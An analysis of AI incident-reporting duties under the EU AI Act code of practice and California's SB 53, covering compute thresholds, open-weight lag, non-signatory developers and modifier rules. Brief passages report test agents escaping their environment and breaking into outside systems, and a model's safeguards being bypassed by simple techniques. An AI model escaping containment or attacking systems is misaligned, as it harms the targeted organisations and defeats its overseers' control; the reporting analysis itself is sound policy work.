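As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 publicly announced models, from 12 developers, that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. OpenAI has eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) have two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each. Epoch identified another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

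The number must be higher now. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives an average of roughly two new models a month above this threshold during 2024. If that pace merely continued, the total would have passed 60 by October 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

Far fewer models exceed California's threshold of 10^26. On the mid-2025 list, only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, is clearly above it. Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but the probable range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may fall below the threshold. Grok 4, released in July 2025, is also estimated to exceed 10^26. That makes two models from xAI and perhaps one from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and over 200 by 2030.

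These projections leave out models that developers never announce. They also count a base model and the versions built on it, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as a single model. At least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 training operations by May 2025, which is roughly the level at which the European Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. Models subject to documentation duties at most therefore outnumber those subject to incident reporting by about ten to one.

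Estimates of training compute are poor near the thresholds, where they matter most. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it expects the figure to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 30. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is "Likely", so the true number could be between about 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^25. The EU's threshold is well inside that range, and California's is just above it.

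When developers disclose too little, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The method also assumes that capability tracks compute, so it tends to overstate the compute of unusually efficient models, which a compute threshold is likely to miss.

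Many recent closed models have no compute estimate. Epoch's table of ECI scores, for example, has none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gives a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025. If that is right, GPT-5 was not a frontier model under California's rules, while Grok 4, which scored slightly lower on the ECI, was.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

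The lag between closed and open-weight models is a fair measure of how much warning the reports could give. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that this lag averaged four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the best ECI score and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

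That is a generous test, because the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. Epoch gives two other reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. The same index gave an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so these figures show no sign that open-weight models are catching up overall.

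The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, did find a narrowing gap in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks from start to finish on their own. One network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude model.

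AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. The networks also have no defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. It cautions that the results can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

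GLM-5.3, which came out in August, can build complete cyber exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the contrast they draw with its own models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no such interest, also assessed GLM-5.3 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI had written that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

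All of these lags are shorter than a year, and Cal OES will publish its incident summary once a year. By the time the public reads about an incident involving a covered model, an open-weight model with similar abilities may already be available to download. The quarterly internal-use summaries are timelier, but only the government sees them.

Better algorithms alone also cannot explain such short lags. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI, against GPT-5's 150, but its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 11 times fewer than GPT-5's. If algorithms become three to six times more efficient each year, they would account for a factor of about two over that period. Distillation, tuning for benchmarks and errors in the estimates presumably explain the rest, in unknown proportions.

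### Chinese developers under SB 53

Most of the leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Do California's reporting rules apply to their developers?

Published estimates put DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5 and other Chinese models below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates 4.4 × 10^24 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and, speculatively, 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The highest figure for a Chinese model on Epoch's mid-2025 list is 3.6 × 10^25, for Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, which Epoch inferred from benchmarks.

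It is harder to tell whether the newest models cross the thresholds. Epoch's May table has no compute figure for GLM-5 or GLM-5.1. According to Zhipu's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Both laws count further training toward a model's total compute, so a model can cross a threshold through repeated upgrades. GLM-5.3 would have needed about 23 times the compute of GLM-4.7 to be a frontier model in California, which seems unlikely, but only 2.3 times to pass the EU's threshold, which is quite possible.

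If a Chinese developer did pass 10^26, it would be less clear whether SB 53 applied. The law's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on location, but California courts generally presume that state laws don't govern conduct outside the state unless the Legislature indicates otherwise. The state could argue that the transparency report is due when a developer makes a model available, and that offering it to Californians is conduct in California. That argument is weaker for the internal-use summaries, since a Chinese company's use of its own model in Beijing has little connection to the state.

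The revenue test would treat these companies inconsistently. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises a finding that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. But revenue from Alibaba's shopping business would count towards the threshold, so Alibaba would be a large frontier developer from the start of its first qualifying training run. An independent laboratory with a better model but revenue of $500 million or less would have to produce only incident reports and short transparency reports. If a company with no assets in the United States ignored the law, the Attorney General would have trouble collecting a penalty.

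The reporting gap remains when American companies host these models. Epoch's table includes versions of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 hosted by Fireworks and Together, two Californian firms that run open-weight models for customers. Neither firm trained the model it hosts, so hosting creates no duty to report to Cal OES, even if a customer uses the model to attack a Californian hospital.

### What governments can do about a model below the threshold

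Unlike California, the EU can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under Annex XIII, it must consider factors including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, degree of autonomy and number of users. The provider of a designated model has the same duties as any other provider in the top class, including reporting incidents. This applies to Chinese providers on the European market whether or not they have signed the code of practice. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, for example to keep up with better algorithms.

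Designation is slower than a threshold, though, because someone has to notice the model and argue that it should be designated. The Commission also knows least about open-weight models below the threshold, since the open-source exemption frees their providers from the technical documentation requirement. It would have to rely on public tests like AISI's or run its own, and if designation took a few months, thousands of people could have downloaded the model by then. The provider would then have to report serious incidents, but it can't see what happens on other people's computers.

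In California, the Legislature would have to amend SB 53 to cover a model below 10^26 operations, however dangerous the model proved.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one and spent more than $5 million on the compute. Governor Hochul's amendments may have removed that clause. Even in the June version, it would have covered few companies because of the Act's $100 million spending threshold. A start-up that spent $10 million distilling a rival's best model would have had no obligations under the Act.

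## Providers that did not sign the EU code of practice

Some of the largest developers have not signed the EU's full code of practice. Meta refused to sign it, xAI signed one of its three chapters, and no major Chinese developer has signed any of it.

Article 55 of the AI Act still requires a non-signatory with a systemic-risk model on the European market to assess and reduce the model's risks and to report serious incidents. Not signing the code changes how the company shows that it complies, how soon its reports are due and how much they must contain.

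### What refusal changes

Providers that signed the code can show that they comply with the Act by pointing to their adherence to the code. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers that did not sign have to tell the AI Office which measures they have taken and explain how those measures satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with those in the code.

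The code is less optional than it looks. Suppose a provider tests its models for dangerous capabilities once a year, while the code calls for an assessment before each major release. The provider can keep its own schedule, but it has to explain why one test a year is enough. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he sees their correspondence with the office. Non-signatories have to comply with the Act, not the chapters, but the code is the AI Office's only detailed standard, so the office will probably measure everyone against it.

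The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. Non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can also expect smaller fines.

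The AI Office could therefore know more about a company that refused to sign than about one that signed, at least on subjects it thinks to ask about. Incidents are harder to discover, because the office can't ask about a specific event it has never heard of. It could request all the incident records that Article 55 requires a provider to keep, but it would learn of each incident only when it asked.

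| | Signatory to the safety chapter | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Must report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | "Without undue delay" |
| Serious security breach that has hurt nobody | Report within 5 days | Arguably no report |
| Account of the model's risks | Model report to the AI Office before the model goes on the market | Risk assessment required, but no fixed date for sending it |
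| Proof of compliance | Adherence to the code | Its own explanation, such as a gap analysis |
| Signatory Taskforce | May join | Not a member |

(The table assumes that both providers have a systemic-risk model.)

A signature doesn't guarantee everything in the middle column. The Commission has said it won't necessarily treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they don't implement all of them immediately after signing. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and if the text changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version, which gives each another chance to leave.

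### What the AI Office loses

The most obvious loss when a provider does not sign is the code's reporting deadlines. They include the two-day and 15-day limits described earlier and, according to the law firm BCLP, a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. BCLP attributes the deadlines to the AI Act itself, which would make them binding on everyone, but this seems to be a mistake, since Article 55 sets none.

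A non-signatory that took 20 days to report a power cut could argue it needed the time to find out whether its model was responsible. The Commission might reply that the code shows what "undue delay" means. The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only two months, so it isn't clear who would win.

The five-day limit matters more than the others, because it affects which events a provider reports as well as when. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the definition doesn't mention security breaches. If thieves copy the weights of a signatory's model, the signatory has five days to tell the AI Office. A non-signatory could argue that it has nothing to report until someone uses the weights to cause harm.

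California doesn't require developers to report a theft that hurts nobody, either. So if a foreign intelligence service stole the most capable model of a developer that hasn't signed the code, the developer would not have to report it to the EU or California, on a narrow but defensible reading of both laws.

Signatories also have to put more into each report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes nine items, the first seven of which belong in the initial report. A provider that doesn't yet have some of the information must record that. The later items include any failure or circumvention of the provider's safeguards, and any patterns from its monitoring that could be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A near miss usually isn't reportable on its own, so this may be the only way the AI Office hears about one.

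A non-signatory has to send only the "relevant information", and it initially decides what is relevant. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for incident reports, which it said would promote consistency and help providers comply with the code (MLex, 2025). Non-signatories can use the template but don't have to. If one company completes it and another sends a two-page letter, the AI Office will find it hard to tell whether their incidents had similar causes.

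The code also requires two documents that describe risk before anything goes wrong. A Safety and Security Framework sets out how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. A model report, which a signatory must give the AI Office before putting a model on the market, covers that model's risks, how the company analysed them and what it did about them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that the risk-management process in this chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, but that the chapter will improve safety only if companies adopt the code widely.

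A non-signatory must also assess risks, but it has no fixed date for submitting the assessment. If a signatory releases a model on 1 March, the AI Office has its report in February. If a non-signatory releases a model on the same day, the AI Office might get an equivalent account in June, after asking for it, when thousands of businesses have already built products on the model.

Finally, providers that did not sign the code are left out of the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, the taskforce promotes consistent interpretation of the code, membership is optional, and most signatories have joined. The taskforce doesn't collect incident reports, so a company's absence doesn't directly remove anything from the record, but the company misses the AI Office's explanations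 there of what it wants.

At the GPAI Signatory Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to assess systemic risk using data on how people use a model after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A provider that analyses such data is more likely to discover an incident. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies include in their safety frameworks so that they can go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

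A signatory that wants to rely on a marginal-risk clause has to know how dangerous its competitor's model is, and the AI Office has to be able to check the signatory's claim about that model. If the competitor has not signed the code, the office may have no model report to check the claim against.

### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. The best known of the 21 are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, Bria AI, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

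In April 2026 the Commission named 28 full signatories of the code. By the start of August, eight were no longer listed (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing) and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. All eight are small and little known, so one possible explanation is that some of them weren't providers of general-purpose models.

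The number of signatories is a poor measure of incident reporting, because most signatories don't have a systemic-risk model. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations is a rough guide to which providers have one.

| Position on the code | Developers on Epoch's list | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral | 21 |
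| Signed the safety chapter only | xAI | 2 |
| Not signed | Meta, Inflection, Zhipu, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia | 10 |

The code's safety chapter therefore covers the developers of about 70% of these models, although only five of the 12 developers have signed it. The figures are rough because Epoch estimated the compute of many of the models, some of them may not be on the European market, and developers have released many more since.

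The other 17 full signatories had no model on the list. Some of them, such as Amazon and Microsoft, may have passed the threshold since, but most of the rest are far below it. Signing the code mostly commits a company without a systemic-risk model to measures on documentation and copyright. The company may also sign the safety chapter, but the Commission then expects it to say which of its models the chapter will apply to. Article 55 doesn't require such a company to report incidents, and signing the code doesn't commit it to do so unless it volunteers a model for the safety chapter.

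So the AI Office probably lost no incident reports when the list of signatories shrank by a quarter in 2026. If Google alone had withdrawn, the list would have lost one name, but the AI Office would no longer have been guaranteed model reports from a company with six of the 33 models.

### Meta

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that Meta wouldn't sign the code. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He shared some European companies' worry that such over-reach would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back businesses that wanted to build on them.

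The complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some merit. Its requirements to report a security breach within five days and to provide data on near misses are more specific than anything in Article 55, and arguably go further. This also means that Meta's refusal to sign is a real loss for the AI Office, which would lose only convenience if the code just restated the Act.

Meta is the only leading American developer that has said it will not sign the code. It had two models on Epoch's list, both from before August 2025. If either was on the EU market by then, Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance with the Act. Meta must already assess risks and report incidents for any systemic-risk model it has put on the EU market since August 2025.

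In July 2026 Meta said that it would sign a code of practice under the AI Act (Reinisch 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). That is a separate code about labelling AI-generated images, video and other media, and it does not cover systemic risk. Meta is still not on the list of signatories to the general-purpose code.

Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't affect its duties in California, because SB 53 applies to developers based on their compute and revenue. Meta is based in California and its revenue is hundreds of times the $500 million threshold, so it becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. None of its models on Epoch's mid-2025 list was clearly above that figure, but a company with Meta's resources has very probably started such a run by now.

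If so, Meta must meet every requirement that SB 53 places on a large frontier developer. Signing the EU code wouldn't have reduced these obligations. Cal OES can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, but not a foreign one.

California's rules also give the AI Office some of the information it loses, because Meta has to publish its safety framework and risk summaries. They don't give it access to Meta's confidential reports to Cal OES, and they don't cover events that only the EU counts as reportable.

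### xAI

xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter and rejected the other two. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

For incident reporting, xAI belongs with OpenAI and Anthropic, although news stories often group it with Meta as a company that resisted the code. xAI has committed to the code's safety chapter, which sets the reporting deadlines and requires a safety framework and model reports. It must prove by other means that it meets the Article 53 duties on documentation, training-data summaries and copyright.

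A provider could also do the opposite and sign the transparency and copyright chapters but not the safety chapter. It would be listed as a signatory and might call itself one, but its incident-reporting commitments would be no more specific than Meta's. No company has done this. The Commission lets providers opt out chapter by chapter, so anyone counting signatories in future should check which chapters each has signed.

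### The Chinese developers

Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot and Zhipu are not on the list of signatories. Ignoring the code has the same legal effect as publicly rejecting it, so in principle these developers have the same obligations as Meta. In practice, their obligations depend first on whether their models are in the systemic-risk class.

The training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be on either side of the EU threshold. If it is above, DeepSeek has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider even though it hasn't signed the code. If it is below, and the Commission hasn't designated the model, DeepSeek doesn't have to report incidents, and signing the code wouldn't by itself change that.

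Only DeepSeek knows its exact figure. A signatory near the threshold has agreed to document its models in a standard form and, if it joins the taskforce, meets the AI Office regularly, so the office has more chances to notice that a model should have been in the higher class. For developers without such contact, the office must rely on outside estimates or use its formal powers.

Zhipu and ByteDance are clearer cases. Both have models on Epoch's list, as does Huawei. If these companies offer those models, or newer ones of similar size, in the EU, Article 55 applies to them, though they have extra time to comply for older models. They would also need to appoint an EU representative, whom the AI Office could contact.

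Making these providers comply is harder. The Act allows the Commission to fine a provider a share of its worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, to restrict a model's availability in the EU. A restriction would hurt a company that sells access to a hosted model, but it would do much less about an open-weight model, because Europeans who had already downloaded the weights would still have them. The companies that the AI Office knows least about are therefore also the least likely to be deterred by its sanctions.

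### The information requests of August 2026

In August 2026, three weeks after it got its new powers, the AI Office used them for the first time by sending formal requests for information to model providers. It sent two groups of requests on different subjects, so the press reports are easy to misread.

The Commission sent its requests on security to developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission asked how companies protect their models, physically and digitally, from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use of a model after release. Mätzler reports that providers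 of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

The requests on training data and copyright went to more than 30 companies. These requests concern Article 53 and have little to do with dangerous capabilities. According to Virkkunen, the companies hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal requests about copyright.

Some reports merge the copyright requests with the security questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv and the legal site Mondaq both give that number for the copyright requests alone. The Commission hasn't said how many companies got the security questions, but it must be far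 fewer, because there aren't 30 developers of the most advanced models.

Sources also differ on the date of the first requests. The best date is 24 August, which Mätzler gives. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv and Borak had reported the requests on 26 August, and Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had acted that week. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed the requests to the press on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

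The Commission hasn't named the providers that received its security questions, so it is unclear whether non-signatories are facing more questions, as the Commission said they would. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider had received the questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Signatories are more likely to have had that kind of dialogue, so the questions may have gone mainly to non-signatories, but this is a guess. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

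Publishing a summary of training data is one of the Act's simplest duties, and a missing summary is easy to spot because it has to be public. A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies had either not published one or not answered the Commission's training-data requests. Some of them may provide older models and have until August 2027. But if so many companies are slow with a public document, some are probably also late with confidential incident reports, which outsiders cannot check.

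According to Euractiv, if a provider doesn't answer a request for information, the Commission can send a second one, after which the provider risks a fine. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the same limit applies to incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the information isn't good enough.

### Does signing the code predict disclosure?

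If signatories were generally more open than non-signatories, a missing signature would suggest that a company's reports were thin. Two published comparisons give signatories a higher score, but neither is strong evidence that signatories are more open.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether the company discloses a particular fact. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and compute, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

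The eight signatories scored 45.0 on average, counting xAI, which signed only one chapter. The five non-signatories, AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 33.8. Wan and colleagues say that signatories score "slightly higher", and attribute most of the gap to the indicators on distribution and use, such as usage policies.

With so few companies, the gap depends on which companies are in each group. If xAI, which scored 14, isn't counted as a signatory, the gap grows to about 19 points. If IBM, which scored 95, is left out, it shrinks to about 4. The scores vary so widely that randomly dividing the 13 companies into groups of eight and five would often produce a gap of 11 points or more. The standard deviation of the gap under random division is about 14 points.

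The average also mixes different kinds of company. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and don't build the largest models. Midjourney is best known for generating images. Without those four, the six remaining signatories averaged about 32 and the three remaining non-signatories (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) about 30. So among the companies that matter most for catastrophic risk, signatories scored about the same as non-signatories. xAI, which had signed the safety chapter, tied for last place.

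Other differences between signatories and non-signatories could explain whatever gap there is in their scores. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, and three of the five non-signatories didn't prepare one, compared with three of the eight signatories. American companies scored slightly higher than others, and two of the five non-signatories are Chinese.

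The timing also rules out a strong effect of the code. The researchers finished scoring before October 2025, within about two months of the Commission's first list of signatories. At most, the index could show that companies that were already more open were more willing to sign. Even that is doubtful for some signatories, such as Mistral, which lost 37 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, more than Meta's 29.

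The second comparison comes from *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printing company, to help German public authorities choose a language model. It tests how well 39 models summarise documents, answer questions and extract topics in German. It also rates them on matters such as energy use, invented facts and provider transparency, which it assesses with a fixed set of questions.

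Signatories scored 27.6 on transparency and non-signatories 26.3, a gap too small to help predict how a particular company will behave. The 39 models also come from far fewer providers, and because the rating concerns the provider, several models from one company don't count as separate pieces of evidence.

Both projects measure what companies tell the public or their customers, but incident reports go to the AI Office in confidence. Only two of the index's 100 indicators concern incidents. One covers whether the company discloses major security incidents involving its model, and the other covers whether it discloses major misuse incidents. A company could earn both points by publishing a few accounts on its website while sending every report to the AI Office late, or earn neither while reporting everything on time. It can also gain points by disclosing how much water it used to train its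 model or how it is organised internally, which is little evidence of whether it would report an accident.

In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of this under the AI Act. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission was in close contact with both companies, which have signed the code. Borak also mentions Meta, which hasn't signed, among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. If Meta had to report its incident to the AI Office, it had the same duty as the other two but no fixed deadline.

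## When changing an open-weight model brings reporting duties

The code of practice is written for companies that develop models and put them on the market. The AI Act does not specify when someone who changes a published model takes on duties of their own. In July 2025 the Commission set a rule that a modifier becomes a provider if the change takes more than a third of the compute used for the original model. California has no separate rule for modifiers, but its definition of a frontier developer excludes almost all of them.

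### The one-third rule

Under a recital in the AI Act, modifying a model can produce a new one. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is hard to judge case by case, so the Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

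The Commission chose a ratio because a fixed number of operations would treat large and small models differently. If someone retrains a whole model, the number of weights is the same in both runs, so it cancels out of the ratio. The rule then depends on whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

If a base model uses 300 billion weights on each token, training it with 5 × 10^25 operations takes about 28 trillion tokens. The threshold at which a company that modifies this model takes on reporting duties is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, or 9 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations can train on almost 6 billion tokens, which is a lot of specialised text, and still be about 1,700 times below the threshold.

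Many developers don't publish their training compute, so the Commission has fallback thresholds for modifiers who can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10^23 operations.

| Original model | Line for a modifier (operations) | How far a fine-tune of 10^22 falls short |
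|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25, figure known | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1,700 times |
| Systemic-risk model, figure unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 330 times |
| 5 × 10^23, figure known | 1.7 × 10^23 | 17 times |
| Model below the systemic-risk class, figure unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3 times |

The fallback thresholds are stricter than the main rule in nearly every case. Almost every systemic-risk model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so a third of its actual training compute is more than a third of 10^25. Someone who modifies the model in the first row but cannot estimate its training compute would become a provider at a fifth of the usual threshold.

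The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any changes a provider makes to its own model after the main training run are part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute they use. If a customer fine-tunes a closed model on the provider's servers, it can be unclear who made the change. The Commission says that an important factor may be who controls the weights. That would usually be the provider in this case, but with a downloaded model it is the person who downloaded it.

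### What a modifier owes after crossing the line

If the original model is below the systemic-risk class, the modifier's duties usually cover only the modification. The technical documentation has to describe the changes and the new training data, and the copyright policy and public summary need to cover only the data that the modifier used. A modifier based outside the EU also has to appoint a representative in the EU. Like other providers of models below the systemic-risk class, the modifier doesn't have to report incidents.

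If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and include an estimate of the compute to two significant figures. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Orrick writes that modifiers' obligations are limited to the modification, but the Commission states that limit only for the documentation required of all providers. The modifier of a systemic-risk model therefore seems to be responsible for assessing the whole model, including capabilities it had before the modification.

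A modifier that releases its version under a free and open-source licence can use the same exemption as other providers. The exemption also means it does not have to appoint a representative.

The exemption doesn't cover every open-weight model. A model doesn't qualify if its licence limits it to research, bans redistribution, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The provider can't charge for the model or offer it only on a website that shows advertisements. It can sell optional support, and can prohibit particular dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate. A modified model doesn't inherit the exemption from its base model, so a company that sells access to its own closed version of an openly licensed model must provide the full set of documents if it crosses the one-third threshold.

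None of this exempts the provider of a systemic-risk model from reporting incidents, as the European Commission's FAQ confirms. A research group that used 2 × 10^25 operations to modify the 5 × 10^25 model and gave the result away would therefore have to report incidents to the AI Office, just as OpenAI does.

The open-source exemption does not itself reduce the number of incident reports, because it covers only models whose providers never had to file any. But it deprives the AI Office of documentation that might have helped it notice that a model belonged in the higher class.

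A company can also become a provider without changing the model. If the original developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the provider. The one-third rule doesn't exempt it, because that rule applies to modifications. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the company could have the full set of duties even if it has never trained a model.

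### California's "own compute" clause

SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts later modifications. Taken alone, this definition would mean that anyone who fine-tuned a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, even for an afternoon, had trained a frontier model and would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents.

California's definition of a frontier developer prevents this. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the person must have used, or intend to use, "at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. A modifier's own work therefore has to exceed 10^26 operations, not counting the compute used to train the downloaded model. For the base model of 5 × 10^25 operations, the modifier would have to use twice as much compute as the original developer, or six times the EU's threshold. The gap is wider for smaller base models, because the EU's threshold falls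 with the size of the base model while California's stays fixed.

Under the clause, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 6 × 10^25, the final model has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total and appears to meet the definition of a frontier model. Neither company has used 10^26 operations on its own, so neither has to report to California.

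SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That is just under a third of 10^26, close to the EU's ratio. A later version also used cost. As the blogger Zvi summarised it in *Guide to SB 1047*, anyone who spent $10 million or more on a fine-tune was responsible for the result, and below that figure the original developer was. Every derivative of a covered model would therefore have had somebody responsible for it, whereas most have nobody under SB 53.

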